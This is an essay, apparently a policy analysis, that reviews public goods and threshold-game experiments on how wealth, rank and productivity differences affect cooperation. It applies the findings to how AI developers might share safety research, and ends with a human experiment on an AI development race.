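In a 20/50/80 group, full cooperation pays each player 75 tokens. The poorest gains 55 and the middle player gains 25, but the richest loses 5. She also loses if everyone contributes at any lower common rate. When all three give half, the account holds 75 and pays each player 37.5, which is less than the 40 she gave. In a group where everyone has 80, each player who gives 40 receives 60 back. A rich player who wants only to do her part in a fair bargain and profit a little would find such a bargain in the equal group but not in the unequal one.

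On this explanation, relative standing matters because it determines how much a player can gain from cooperation. But that gain cannot fully explain how much players contributed. For players with 20 tokens, full cooperation yields a gain of 10 in an equal group and 55 in a 20/50/80 group, yet their contribution rate rose only from 44% to 49%. Middle players had as much to gain in unequal groups as in equal ones, but on average they contributed less in the unequal groups. They may have been reacting to the low totals that resulted when rich players held back, since many people contribute only if others do.

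Students in unequal pairs did not contribute significantly less than students in equal pairs in an experiment where even the richer player profited from full cooperation. In *My Poor(er) Friend*, Battiston, Gamba and Harrison (2024) paired 224 students in Pisa and Milan for 15 rounds and gave each of them either €5 or €10 a round. With a marginal return of 0.75, full cooperation in an unequal pair paid each player €11.25, more than the richer player's €10 endowment. Battiston and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which rich and poor players gave similar shares of their endowments except when the distribution was extremely unequal.

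These results suggest that moderate inequality does little harm as long as the richest participant still comes out ahead. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. Pairs may cooperate better because two players can reward and punish each other directly, which is harder for three.

In an experiment by Lange, Schmitz and Schwirplies, players could contribute to a global public good that benefited everyone or to local ones that benefited only players with a particular endowment. Inequality reduced the rich players' contributions to the global good. Rich participants may thus be the first to leave the widest forms of sharing, which would matter if leading AI developers could choose between a fund open to all and an arrangement among themselves.

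### Comparisons that leave payoffs unchanged

Battiston and colleagues point out a limitation of ordinary equal groups. Players in these groups do not know that other groups have different endowments, so those with 20 tokens have no reason to feel poor and those with 80 have no reason to feel rich. In Battiston and colleagues' own experiment, everyone knew that both endowments existed, including the students in equal pairs.

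Levi and Ramalingam (2025), in *Absolute versus Relative Poverty and Wealth*, studied this kind of knowledge in an online experiment. Members of the same group had equal resources, but resources could differ between groups. Another group's wealth did not affect a player's own earnings. Contributions were very similar whether all the groups were poor or all were rich. When rich and poor groups coexisted, the rich groups contributed less.

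This is a stricter test of relative standing than the 2016 experiment. A rich player's endowment, her partners' endowments, the group total and the gain from cooperation are all the same whether or not poor groups exist, so her behavior can change only because of the comparison. Levi and Ramalingam found suggestive evidence that the effect was partly due to a stereotype that rich people contribute less than poor people. A player who learns that her group is rich may expect little from her partners and give less herself. The working paper, Levi and Ramalingam (2023), *Absolute vs. relative poverty and wealth*, also attributed the result to a dislike of inequality within and between groups. The published version's abstract omits that explanation, so the cause of the effect is less certain than the effect.

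Comparison with outsiders made the rich side give less in Levi and Ramalingam's experiment, but it can instead make the disadvantaged side give less. In *Exposure to Inequality may Cause Under-Provision of Public Goods* (2020), groups earned different returns from the public good. Groups that learned of another group's higher return contributed less, and groups that learned of a lower return contributed more. The low-return groups reacted more strongly. One possible reason for the difference between the experiments is that a low return makes a group's own project look like a poor investment, while a high endowment does not indicate how good the project is.

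Rank can also vary when endowments are equal. Gong and Sanfey (2017), in *Social rank and social cooperation*, ranked participants by performance on a reaction-time task and then had them play a modified public goods game. The highest-ranked participants tended to cooperate more than the lowest-ranked. With money, the pattern is usually the opposite, and the richest give the smallest share. A high rank on a test does not make a given share more expensive to contribute, and people who have just done well may feel generous or secure.

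If the same held for organizations, a developer ahead in capability might be more willing to share than one ahead in money. But a lead on a reaction-time task has no commercial value that sharing could destroy. The psychological evidence is also unsettled. *“Support the strong” or “Help the weak?”*, a study of whether people cooperate more with those who do better or worse than themselves, describes earlier findings as inconclusive.

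Differences in wealth may harm cooperation most when they coincide with another division. Battiston and colleagues randomly divided their students into two teams, which competed in a trivia quiz before the game. Contributions did not change significantly when partners differed only in team or only in endowment, but they were particularly low when partners differed in both. The researchers tested that combination only in sessions where one whole team was rich and the other poor, and the students knew it, so the low contributions may come from this arrangement as much as from the individual pairing. American and Chinese AI developers differ in both nationality and compute, and their position looks more like those sessions than like a game between anonymous players of unequal wealth.

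### Pooling the experiments

A single experiment of this size cannot show much about how the degree of inequality matters. *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) combines the individual decisions from 24 published experiments, with 7,650 participants in 2,064 groups. All used public goods games with a fixed marginal return, real money and groups of at least three. The data include the 2016 experiment, whose 210 students make up under 3% of the participants.

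Groups with equal endowments contributed 58.6% of them, compared with 45.6% for groups with unequal endowments. Some of the experiments had no equal groups, so part of this difference could come from other features of their design. Suchon and Théroude controlled for such features, including group size, the marginal return and the value of the endowment. Players with more than their group's median endowment still contributed about 11 points less than members of equal groups, while players at or below the median contributed about the same.

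The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all players have the same amount, towards 1, when one player has everything. For comparison, the 20/50/80 groups have a Gini coefficient of about 0.27. The table gives the contribution rates that the researchers' statistical model predicts.

| Gini coefficient | Poor players | Rich players | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
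| 0.06 | 56% | 53% | 3.5 points |
| 0.13 | 55% | 49% | 6 points |
| 0.25 | 53% | 41% | 12 points |
| 0.45 | 51% | 31% | 20 points |

As inequality rises, the rich give a much smaller share, while the change for the poor is small and not statistically significant. The bottom row is the least certain. Only two of the 24 experiments had an average Gini coefficient above 0.26. One of them, a 2021 experiment by Oliver Hauser and colleagues with 900 participants, had an average of 0.45 and no equal groups for comparison. The 20-point figure therefore depends heavily on a single experiment. In groups of three, the "poor" also include the middle player, and middle players did cut their contributions in two of the three versions of the 2016 experiment.

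The widening gap could again reflect what the rich stand to gain. The average marginal return in these experiments was 0.46, so in a group with 100 tokens in total, full cooperation would give each player 46. If the players start with 10, 20, 30 and 40 tokens, the Gini coefficient is 0.25 and the richest player still profits from full cooperation. If they start with 10, 10, 10 and 70, the coefficient is 0.45 and the richest player loses 24 tokens. A designer who knows only that the Gini coefficient is high cannot tell whether the richest participant is reluctant because of her rank or because cooperating would cost her money.

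Suchon and Théroude also estimate that an additional dollar of endowment, in 1998 prices, was associated with a contribution rate about 0.1 points lower. The average endowment was worth about $6, so doubling it would lower the predicted rate by less than one point. By comparison, a rise of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient was associated with a fall of almost 6 points among the rich. The estimate for absolute resources is weaker evidence than the one for inequality because endowment values depend largely on which experiment people took part in.

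The gap between rich and poor widened with inequality whether players earned their endowments or received them by chance. It also widened whether or not players could pay to punish one another, though somewhat less when they could. With punishment available, both rich and poor cut their contributions as inequality rose, and the difference between their responses had a p-value of 0.06.

In the first round, the rich reduced their contributions no more than the poor did as inequality rose (p = 0.932). The difference appeared only from the second round onward. First-round players have not yet seen what anyone else gives, so they can react only to the endowments and their own expectations. This suggests that rich players in very unequal groups become especially reluctant to contribute during the game rather than starting out that way, perhaps because they see low totals or learn how little they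 get back.

This seems to conflict with the 2016 experiment, in which the rich gave 32% over the first five rounds while players with the same endowment in equal groups gave 63%. The results are compatible if most of that difference arose in rounds two to five. Also, the pooled test measures whether more inequality widens the gap between rich and poor, whereas the 2016 comparison measures whether the rich give less than they would among equals.

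For laboratories, the timing suggests that a promising start to a joint program is poor evidence that the richest member will continue to contribute its share. It also suggests that a program could keep that member's support by reporting early what the others had contributed and what the richest member had gained. Nobody has tested this with organizations.

### A model of conformity, and where it fails

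Suchon and Théroude reject inequality aversion as the main motive in these games, because the rich contribute a smaller share than the poor instead of a larger one. Their alternative assumes that people want money but feel uncomfortable when they depart from the contribution rate they expect of others. If e is a player's endowment, s the share she contributes, ŝ the average share she expects from the others and m the marginal return, she chooses s to maximize

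money earned − γ × (s − ŝ)².

The number γ measures how much she minds standing out. If she increases s slightly, she loses (1 − m) × e in money for each unit of the increase, and her discomfort falls by 2γ × (ŝ − s). She stops when the two are equal, which gives

s = ŝ − (1 − m) × e / (2γ).

Everyone therefore gives somewhat less than they expect of others, and the rich fall further short because the same share costs them more money. As inequality rises, that cost grows for the rich, who reduce their share, and shrinks for the poor, who would increase theirs if their expectations stayed the same. In the data the poor hardly change their share, so Suchon and Théroude infer that people expect less of one another in more unequal groups and that this cancels the increase. Levi and Ramalingam's evidence of a stereotype about the rich fits that inference.

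The model explains why rich and poor differ within a group, but its formula contains the absolute endowment, so it also makes a prediction about equal groups, which the 2016 experiment contradicts. In the 20/50/80 groups, the poorest gave 49% and the richest 33%. A γ of about 94 produces that difference if both expected the same of others. A player with 20 tokens then gives about 5 points less than she expects of others, and a player with 80 gives about 21 points less.

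The same shortfalls should appear in equal groups. Players who all have 80 tokens should contribute much less than players who all have 20, but the 80-token groups contributed 51% and the 20-token groups 44%. The model can match these figures only if players in the richer groups expected about 23 points more from their partners, a rate of about 73%, and kept expecting that for 20 rounds while their partners gave 51%. That is implausible. Suchon and Théroude derive their predictions for a group whose total money is fixed, so anyone who becomes richer in absolute terms also becomes richer relative to the others. This is the same confound as in the usual experiment.

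A small change would remove the conflict. Suppose people mind standing out more when the sums at stake in their group are larger, so that γ is a constant, g, times the group's average endowment, ē. The formula becomes

s = ŝ − (1 − m) × (e / ē) / (2g).

Only the player's endowment relative to the average now matters. In an equal group e/ē is always 1, so the contribution rate does not depend on whether everyone has 20 tokens or 80. In all three unequal versions of the experiment, e/ē is 0.4 for the poorest player and 1.6 for the richest, which roughly fits the similar gaps between their contribution rates. This model is a guess that fits the data after the fact, and it doesn't explain the middle players' low rates unless their expectations were lower too. It implies that a participant's budget relative to the group's average is a better first measure of its likely contribution rate than the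 budget itself.

A lower contribution rate need not mean a smaller contribution. In groups with endowments of 32, 80 and 128 tokens, the richest player gave 18% of her endowment, or 23 tokens, and the poorest gave 43%, or 14 tokens. Xu and Marandola (2023), reviewing the literature in *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital*, likewise found that the rich often fail to give a fair share in proportion to their means but give at least as much as others in absolute terms. Whether people judge fairness by amount or by proportion may depend on their own wealth. Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022), in *On a Mechanism that Improves Efficiency and Reduces Inequality*, found that players put more emphasis on amounts when they were rich and on proportions when they were poor. This supports the conjecture of Hariskos and colleagues that each side favors the fairness rule under which it pays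 less. A laboratory that gives the most money to a safety fund but the smallest share of its budget could sincerely believe it is doing more than its part.

### Wealth outside the laboratory

Studies of people's actual wealth have produced conflicting results, though one might expect them to provide better evidence than experimental endowments, which last about an hour. Suchon and Théroude's review lists a 2010 paper by Paul Piff and colleagues among the studies in which richer people were more selfish, and a 2021 field experiment by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop among those with the opposite result, although the latter's title claims only that higher status does not predict less prosocial behavior. Other studies found no significant difference.

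A second group of studies tested whether high earners behave differently in more unequal places, which comes closer to separating relative from absolute resources. Stéphane Côté, Julian House and Robb Willer reported in 2015 that high earners were less generous where inequality was high. In 2019, Stefan Schmukle, Martin Korndörfer and Boris Egloff found no such effect, and Hagen von Hermanni and Andreas Tutić found the reverse. In 2020, Côté and Willer described the replications as mixed, and Schmukle and Egloff replied that new attempts had provided no evidence for the effect.

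These studies disagree partly because they measured different behavior. Côté and colleagues used a dictator game, in which one person decided how many of their lottery tickets to give to another, who had no say. The later studies relied partly on self-reported donations and volunteering, and Schmukle and colleagues also used a version of a trust game. The giver in a dictator game gets nothing back, while everyone in a public goods game shares in the result. Someone could be generous in one and uncooperative in the other, so even a settled answer about generosity would not carry over directly to cooperation.

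Another reason is that nobody assigns real wealth at random. Rich people may differ from poor people in upbringing, education or outlook, and people in unequal places may differ from people in equal ones, so researchers cannot easily isolate the effect of money itself. A richer household also usually has both more money and a higher position among its neighbors, the same confound as in the simplest experiments. Absolute resources can also affect generosity without any difference in character. If €20 matters less to a rich household, it may give €20 more readily than a poor household that cares just as much about the recipient.

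Georgantzís and Proestakis combined the two approaches in *Accounting for real wealth in heterogeneous-endowment public good games*. They asked economics students at the University of Crete about their families' property and income and classified each student as relatively rich or poor. Then 96 of them played a public goods game once, in groups of four, with a marginal return of 0.5 and endowments of €10 or €20. Some groups learned their members' relative real-world wealth, and others did not.

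As in most experiments, students with €20 contributed more money than those with €10 but a smaller share of what they had. Unequal endowments, however, raised contributions by about 20 percentage points of the endowment in the researchers' regressions. This differs from the pooled result, but the game had only one round, so the decline that Suchon and Théroude found after the first round could not occur. Each richer student in the unequal groups also had only a third of the group's money and would have gained from full cooperation.

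Information about real wealth lowered contributions by about 22 points. Georgantzís and Proestakis also report that students who were rich both at home and in the game gave a larger share than those who were poor in both, but their regression coefficients add up to a share about 16 points smaller. With 24 groups spread over seven versions of the game, neither reading is reliable. The effect of information is consistent with Levi and Ramalingam's finding that people give less when they learn they are on the richer side, though here the poorer students gave less too.

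## Checking what kind of project is being shared

In most of the experiments so far, each token in the common account paid out the same amount however many tokens were already there, and a token was equally productive whoever gave it. Many shared safety projects lack one or both of these features. Changing either one can make players with the same money and rank behave very differently.

### When the richer player is also the more productive

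A participant's productivity is the common benefit that each unit it contributes produces. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) varied productivity and money separately. The study recruited 436 people online and matched them in pairs for at least 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each pair had 100 tokens a round, split either 50/50 or 75/25. The game multiplied each contribution by the giver's productivity and divided the result equally between the two players. A token from someone with a productivity of 1.9 returned 0.95 to each player, so the giver lost 0.05. With a productivity of 1.3, a token returned 0.65 to each player and the giver lost 0.35.

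Inequality is aligned when the richer player is also the more productive one, and misaligned when the poorer player is more productive. In the table, the surplus is the pair's total payoff minus the 100 tokens it started with.

| Version | Tokens | Productivity (same order) | Contribution rate | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50/50 | 1.6/1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3 |
| Only endowments differ | 75/25 | 1.6/1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4 |
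| Only productivity differs | 50/50 | 1.9/1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8 |
| Aligned inequality | 75/25 | 1.9/1.3 | 73.5% | 55.1 |
| Misaligned inequality | 75/25 | 1.3/1.9 | 45.5% | 23.1 |

Three of these versions gave one player 75 tokens and her partner 25. The richer player contributed 47% of her tokens when both were equally productive, 73% when she was more productive, and 40% when she was less productive. Her absolute resources and relative standing were the same in all three, so neither can explain the differences.

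Hauser and colleagues explain it by what each player can lose in later rounds. Let C be the net cost to a player of contributing everything, after counting the return on her own tokens, and let B be what she receives from her partner's contribution. If she withholds and her partner then stops giving for good, she saves C now but loses B − C in every later round. When each round has a probability δ of leading to another, she can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds. Contributing is worthwhile if

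C ≤ (B − C) × δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to C ≤ δ × B.

When the richer player has 75 tokens and both players are equally productive, her net cost of contributing everything (C) is 15 and her gain from the other player's full contribution (B) is 20. She therefore needs the probability of another round (δ) to be at least 0.75. If she is also the more productive player (aligned inequality), C falls to 3.75 and B to 16.25, so a δ of about 0.23 is enough. If she is the less productive player (misaligned inequality), C is 26.25 and B is 23.75, so she would lose money by cooperating fully even if the game went on forever.

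After round 20 of the experiment, the chance of another round was 50%, so full cooperation was then sustainable only in versions that need a δ below 0.5. These were full equality (0.25), different productivities with equal endowments (0.37) and aligned inequality (0.23), the only three versions with contribution rates above 70%.

The condition also shows why extreme inequality always prevents cooperation. If one player holds nearly all the tokens, the others have almost nothing to give her, so B is close to zero. For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player holds about 69% of the tokens.

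In theory, aligned inequality makes cooperation more stable and gives more tokens to the more productive player. The data support the second advantage more clearly. Aligned pairs contributed about as much as pairs with the same productivities and equal endowments (73.5% against 72.8%), but they earned a larger surplus because more of their tokens came from the player with a productivity of 1.9.

These results also qualify what the student pairs in Pisa and Milan suggested, that inequality does little harm if the richest participant profits from full cooperation. When only endowments differed, the richer player would have received 80 tokens from full cooperation instead of 75, but contributions still fell from 72% to 49%. That profit may be too small to outweigh the risk that the partner will stop giving. In Pisa and Milan, the richer student's profit was €1.25 on €10, almost twice as large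 in proportion.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the comparison in a much larger study. Over 1,600 students played 16 versions of the game in a computer room in Beijing. Five versions used pairs, the same productivities as before and steady returns (the benefit grows in proportion to contributions). Each pair had 48 tokens a round, split 24/24 or 36/12. Each student played at least 20 rounds in one role, then switched roles with a new partner.

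Contribution rates were about 70% under full equality, under aligned inequality and when only productivity differed. They were significantly lower when only endowments differed, and lowest, at about 55%, under misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus. Both players gave everything they had in 43.5% of rounds under aligned inequality and 18.3% under misaligned inequality.

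Players mostly gave more when their partner had given more in the previous round. In groups of four, with two players of each type, contribution rates no longer differed much between versions, but aligned inequality still gave the largest surplus. This advantage has appeared among online workers and Chinese students, in pairs and in groups of four, so it is probably not a quirk of one sample. All these games had steady returns, as did the 24 experiments behind the pooled finding that the rich give less as inequality rises.

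### When nothing happens below a minimum

The other eight versions in the 2026 study were threshold projects, which pay off only if total contributions reach a minimum. In pairs, each player received 20 tokens if the two contributions, multiplied by productivity, reached a fixed level. If they fell short, both players lost whatever they had contributed. Contributing more than necessary earned nothing extra.

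The players therefore had to agree on how much each would contribute. The researchers set the threshold so that a pair would just reach it if each player gave half of their tokens. The table shows other ways to reach it, calculated from the figures in Wang and colleagues. Each cell lists the two players' contributions in the same order as their endowments.

| Endowments | Productivity | Threshold | Equal proportions | Equal amounts | Only the more productive pays |
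|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24/24 | 1/1 | 24 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 | – |
| 24/24 | 3/1 | 48 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 | 16 and 0 |
| 36/12 | 1/1 | 24 | 18 and 6 | 12 and 12 | – |
| 36/12 (aligned) | 3/1 | 60 | 18 and 6 | Not possible | 20 and 0 |
| 36/12 (misaligned) | 1/3 | 36 | 18 and 6 | 9 and 9 | 0 and 12 |

When endowments are equal, two ideas of fairness, contributing equal amounts and contributing equal proportions, lead to the same contributions. The two rules differ when one player has 36 tokens and the other 12. If the players are equally productive, equal proportions leave the richer player with 38 tokens and the poorer with 26, while equal amounts leave them with 44 and 20. Both players are better off under either rule than if neither contributed, but they prefer different rules.

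Suppose the richer player gives 12 because she expects equal amounts, and the poorer gives 6 because he expects equal proportions. Their total of 18 is below the threshold of 24. They end the round with 24 and 6 tokens, so both are worse off than if neither had contributed. If each makes the more generous assumption instead, they give 30 and waste 6.

Pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold significantly less often than pairs with equal endowments, and they earned less in total. Unlike with steady returns, aligning endowments with productivity did not prevent this. The failures were concentrated in the early rounds, when many pairs gave too much or too little. In groups of four, the success rate stayed low throughout, whether or not endowments were aligned with productivity, which suggests that the problem is harder to solve by trial and error with more participants.

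Reciprocity was of little help in the threshold games, where a player's contribution had a weak or negative relationship with what their partner had given in the previous round. A generous contribution encourages the partner to give more when returns are steady, but when there is a threshold, the partner may conclude that they can safely give less.

The table also gives reason to doubt that all the failures come from disagreement over whether to contribute equal amounts or equal proportions. Under aligned inequality, equal amounts would require 15 tokens from each player, and the poorer player has only 12. Those players more likely disagreed about whether the richer and more productive player should make the whole contribution. That would take 20 tokens in total instead of 24, but it would leave her with the same 36 tokens she started with. In a substantial share of these pairs, only the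 richer player contributed, but the most common pattern was still for both to give half of their tokens.

*Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 558 participants played threshold games in pairs. In some games, one player had two or three times the money or productivity of the other. About 90% of pairs reached the threshold when the players were fully equal and when only productivity differed. Fewer did when one player had more money, and it made little difference whether that player had twice or three times as much. Even a moderate inequality in money may therefore be enough to make threshold projects fail more often. The 2026 study reuses this experiment's data for three of its five threshold versions with pairs, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

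When pairs with unequal endowments failed, usually either the richer player alone or both players had given less than half of their tokens. The poorer player alone was responsible in a clear minority of failures. In a questionnaire afterwards, by far the most common view was that it was fair for both players to give equal proportions. Everyone had played both roles by then, which may have made their answers more impartial. Still, the gap between those answers and the richer players' behavior suggests that some of the disagreement comes from self-interest rather than sincere differences about fairness. If so, agreeing on a principle before anyone knows who will be rich could help, although laboratories already know which of them are richer.

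The students could not talk to one another, whereas laboratories can negotiate and sign a contract. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often laboratories would miss a threshold through misunderstanding. But they may understate the difficulty of reaching one, because the students knew exactly where the threshold was, while nobody knows how much testing capacity is enough.

### Rich and poor players facing a common danger

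Experiments modeled on climate change come closer to these conditions because players can sometimes communicate and the aim is to avoid a loss. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* describes the standard version, the collective-risk game. A group contributes money towards a target over several rounds, and players risk losing their remaining money unless the group reaches the target.

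*Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) added inequality to this game. Groups that missed the target had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. A computer made the decisions in the first three rounds to represent inherited wealth and debt. In the unequal version, it took €4 a round from half of the group and nothing from the other half, so the rich players began making their own choices with €40 and the poor players with €28. Inequality reduced the chance of reaching the target, even though this gap was smaller than in the threshold experiments in Beijing.

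Communication greatly increased success, and successful groups tended to eliminate the inequality during the game. In an earlier version of the study, *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel, 2010), players communicated by announcing non-binding targets. All the successful groups agreed on what was fair, while failing groups often disagreed about how far to reduce the inequality. This supports the explanation that unequal players failed in the Beijing results because they expected different contributions from one another. It also suggests an easy remedy, since announcing targets can reveal the disagreement before anyone has lost money.

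Successful groups may have become more equal because they cooperated, or they may have cooperated because their rich members were willing to pay more. Comparing successful and failed groups cannot show which happened, because the experimenters did not randomly assign how generous the rich members were. The evidence for an effect of communication is stronger because the experimenters controlled who could communicate.

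In 2011, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a different remedy, an intermediate target before the final one. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues list it among the measures that reduce the harm from unequal endowments. One likely reason is that a smaller, earlier target lets participants discover that they disagree while they can still correct it. Wang and colleagues also note that inequality did less harm when the instructions described the decision as contributing rather than keeping, and in amounts rather than proportions.

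*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which players who exchanged messages about their mood and expectations achieved better results, even in culturally mixed groups. The improvement came from cooperative players, who were less discouraged when the group fell behind. Determined free riders did not change their behavior.

The value of a pledge also depends on who makes it. *Un-Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas* describes an online game in which two participants met a third whose trustworthiness they either knew or could not observe. Only trustworthy players could increase cooperation by pledging. A laboratory with a record of broken commitments would therefore gain little from announcing a contribution, however large its budget.

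The climate games differ from safety research in what the rich have at stake. A player with €40 left loses more in a disaster than one with €28, which gives her another reason to contribute. The richest AI developer may also have the most revenue to lose after a serious accident, but the harm to the public would not be in proportion to anyone's budget. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* points out that poor participants have a reason to contribute too, because a catastrophe threatens them as much as anyone else. A small country with no leading AI company has the same reason to contribute to safety research.

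### Classifying a safety project

In their discussion, Wang and colleagues distinguish steady returns from a threshold by whether the effect of one contribution depends on what the others give. Someone designing a shared safety project can test for this in four steps.

1. Imagine that only one participant contributes, and ask whether anyone benefits. If they do, imagine that the others have already contributed a lot, and ask whether the same contribution would add about as much. Two positive answers indicate steady returns. If a lone contribution achieves nothing, the project has a threshold.
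2. If there is a threshold, ask whether one participant's money can replace what another withholds, and whether any single participant would gain enough to pay the whole cost.
3. Ask who produces the most common benefit per unit spent on this particular work, and whether that participant also has the most money.
4. Compare what the richest participant would receive under full cooperation with what it would have if it kept everything. If it would lose, or only just gain, expect it to hold back.

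| Project | What a lone contribution achieves | Kind of project | Can money replace a missing participant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing interpretability results | One useful paper | Steady returns | Largely |
| A fund that pays for many separate studies | One more study | Steady returns | Yes |
| A common test facility | Nothing until the facility can run the largest models | Threshold | Yes |
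| An agreement that needs every leading developer | Nothing while one stays outside | Threshold | No |

A single result in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, can help any laboratory that reads it, even if nobody else publishes that year. Returns may eventually diminish, but no minimum amount of work is needed before the research becomes useful. The UK's Alignment Project is similar, because a smaller fund would pay for fewer studies. In such projects, a small laboratory can begin without waiting for the large ones, and the others can respond to what it does.

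A test facility with half the necessary chips may be unable to run the model it was meant to test. Participants should therefore agree on who pays what before they start, ideally with announced contributions and an intermediate goal. But if one government or company values the facility at more than its full cost, the others' contributions are not essential, and the main question is whether that member will pay for everyone. Once the facility is open, additional chips let it run more tests, so its returns become steadier. The kind of project can thus change along the way, and the cost-sharing arrangement may have to change with it.

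An agreement to hold back that takes effect only if every leading developer joins works differently, because Alder's money can't replace Birch's participation. The smallest necessary participant can block the agreement just as the largest can, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily give a developer more control. The threshold games described here don't represent this case well, because contributions in them were interchangeable. The experiments offer some guidance on stating expectations early, but not on how often such agreements succeed.

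Some projects combine the two kinds. One company's report of a dangerous incident can warn everyone else immediately, so reporting has steady returns. But researchers need reports from most companies to tell whether such incidents are becoming more frequent across the industry. A designer could start with the warnings and add the statistics when enough companies have joined.

### Compute, ideas and who should do the work

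Inequality among AI developers is aligned if compute makes a laboratory more productive at safety research. In these experiments, productivity means the benefit from each unit spent. A rich laboratory could do ten times as much research as a small team and still get less from each dollar.

Compute probably raises productivity for work on the largest models, because a team with few chips may be unable to run a model the size of Kimi K3. The leading developers also have unreleased models, records of how those models were trained, and staff who know them well. An outside team would spend much of its money reaching the same starting point. For tests of dangerous abilities in unreleased models, inequality is therefore likely to be aligned, meaning that the teams with the most resources are also the most productive.

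The advantage is less obvious for designing a new kind of test, finding a flaw in a safety argument, or studying mechanisms that also occur in small models. These tasks depend more on ideas and skilled researchers, and a thousand more chips may add little. Inequality is misaligned if the team with the best ideas has the least money. In the pairs with steady returns, misaligned inequality produced the lowest contributions and the smallest surplus.

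The obvious remedy is to shift resources to the better team, and Hauser and colleagues argue that money is usually easier to move than skill, at least in the short run. Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games*, give the rule of thumb that a more productive player should have a larger endowment. But the 2019 payoffs show why a rich player might not agree to this. The less productive player earned 79.5 tokens a round when she had 75 of the pair's 100 tokens, 72.2 when she had 50 and 70.8 when she had 25. Giving up 25 or 50 tokens would have reduced her earnings by roughly 7 to 9 tokens a round, even though the pair would have earned 21 to 32 more.

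A rich laboratory does better by paying a more productive small team to do shared research than by giving it money to use as it likes. Suppose the laboratory has a productivity of 1.3 and the team 1.9. If the laboratory spends a unit on shared research itself, it gets 0.65 back and loses 0.35. If it pays the team to spend the unit on shared research, it gets 0.95 back and loses only 0.05, and everyone else benefits more. The payment must be tied to shared research, because the laboratory gets nothing back from a unit the team spends on its own products.

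The small team is unlikely to sustain a steady-return project alone. Hübner and colleagues show that in their model, cooperation can last only if at least two players contribute, since a lone contributor would always do better by stopping. They also find that when one player is the most productive, contributions that vary over time can yield more benefit per unit contributed than a constant amount from everyone. A joint program can therefore be stable without equal payments every year.

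These calculations assume that the funder can recognize the better team. Hauser and colleagues warn that the right degree of inequality is hard to find when productivity is imperfectly known, and a laboratory may overrate its own researchers. The calculations also assume that the team's tenth million does as much good as its first. METR's difficulty in hiring researchers suggests that small organizations can run short of people before money. In that case, access to models or experienced staff on loan could help more than a larger grant.

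## Judging how a lead or a lag changes restraint

A developer that exercises restraint loses time more than money, and the public goods game offers no reward for being ahead. Evidence about restraint therefore has to come from experiments and models in which participants race. In a race, relative standing means how far ahead or behind a participant is.

### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that paired people online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round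 on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had made that choice, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

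These rules strongly reward a small lead. If both players are safe throughout a nine-round race, each earns 9 units plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe wins outright with 110.4 units and has only a 10% chance of losing them, so the average payoff is about 99. If both players always choose unsafely, they tie with 68 units each and a 90% chance of losing them, for an average of 6.8.

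The researchers preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected safer play with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap, but players made unsafe choices 56% of the time with both. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but found no significant relationship. They later added the 10% cap, with which players made unsafe choices 64% of the time, a barely significant increase (p = 0.049). About 69% of these later participants were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the earlier groups, so the change in sample may explain part of the increase.

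The findings about position come from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The regressions estimate how a one-step lead changes the odds of an unsafe choice, depending on what both players did in the previous round. The table converts the estimates from the fullest regression into probabilities for a player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time.

| Previous round | Effect of a one-step lead on the log odds | Chance of an unsafe choice |
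|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Only the player unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

After both players had chosen safe development, a lead made players more careful (p = 0.048). But in the same regression, the interaction between a player's lead and their own previous unsafe choice is positive (0.466, p = 0.011) and more than cancels this effect, so a lead made players who had just chosen unsafe development slightly more likely to do so again.

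Even the protective effect in the first row loses significance (p = 0.113) when the regression leaves out each player's first-round choice. In simpler regressions without interactions, the effect of a lead is slightly positive. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support.

The rival's previous choice was a steadier predictor. In the same regression, an unsafe choice by the rival was associated with an increase in the chance of an unsafe response from 50% to about 65% (p = 0.002). This resembles conditional cooperation in public goods games, though the researchers caution that these associations may not be causal.

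All players in this experiment started level. A player could get ahead only by making more unsafe choices than the rival, and a one-step lead meant exactly two more unsafe choices. The leaders were therefore people who had already taken more risks, not people with more money or compute. Because losers faced no setback risk, a player who expected to lose could choose unsafe development without penalty. Trailing players may have been responding to that rule rather than to a fear of falling behind. In real AI development, an accident at a trailing company can also do harm.

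### Language models in the same race

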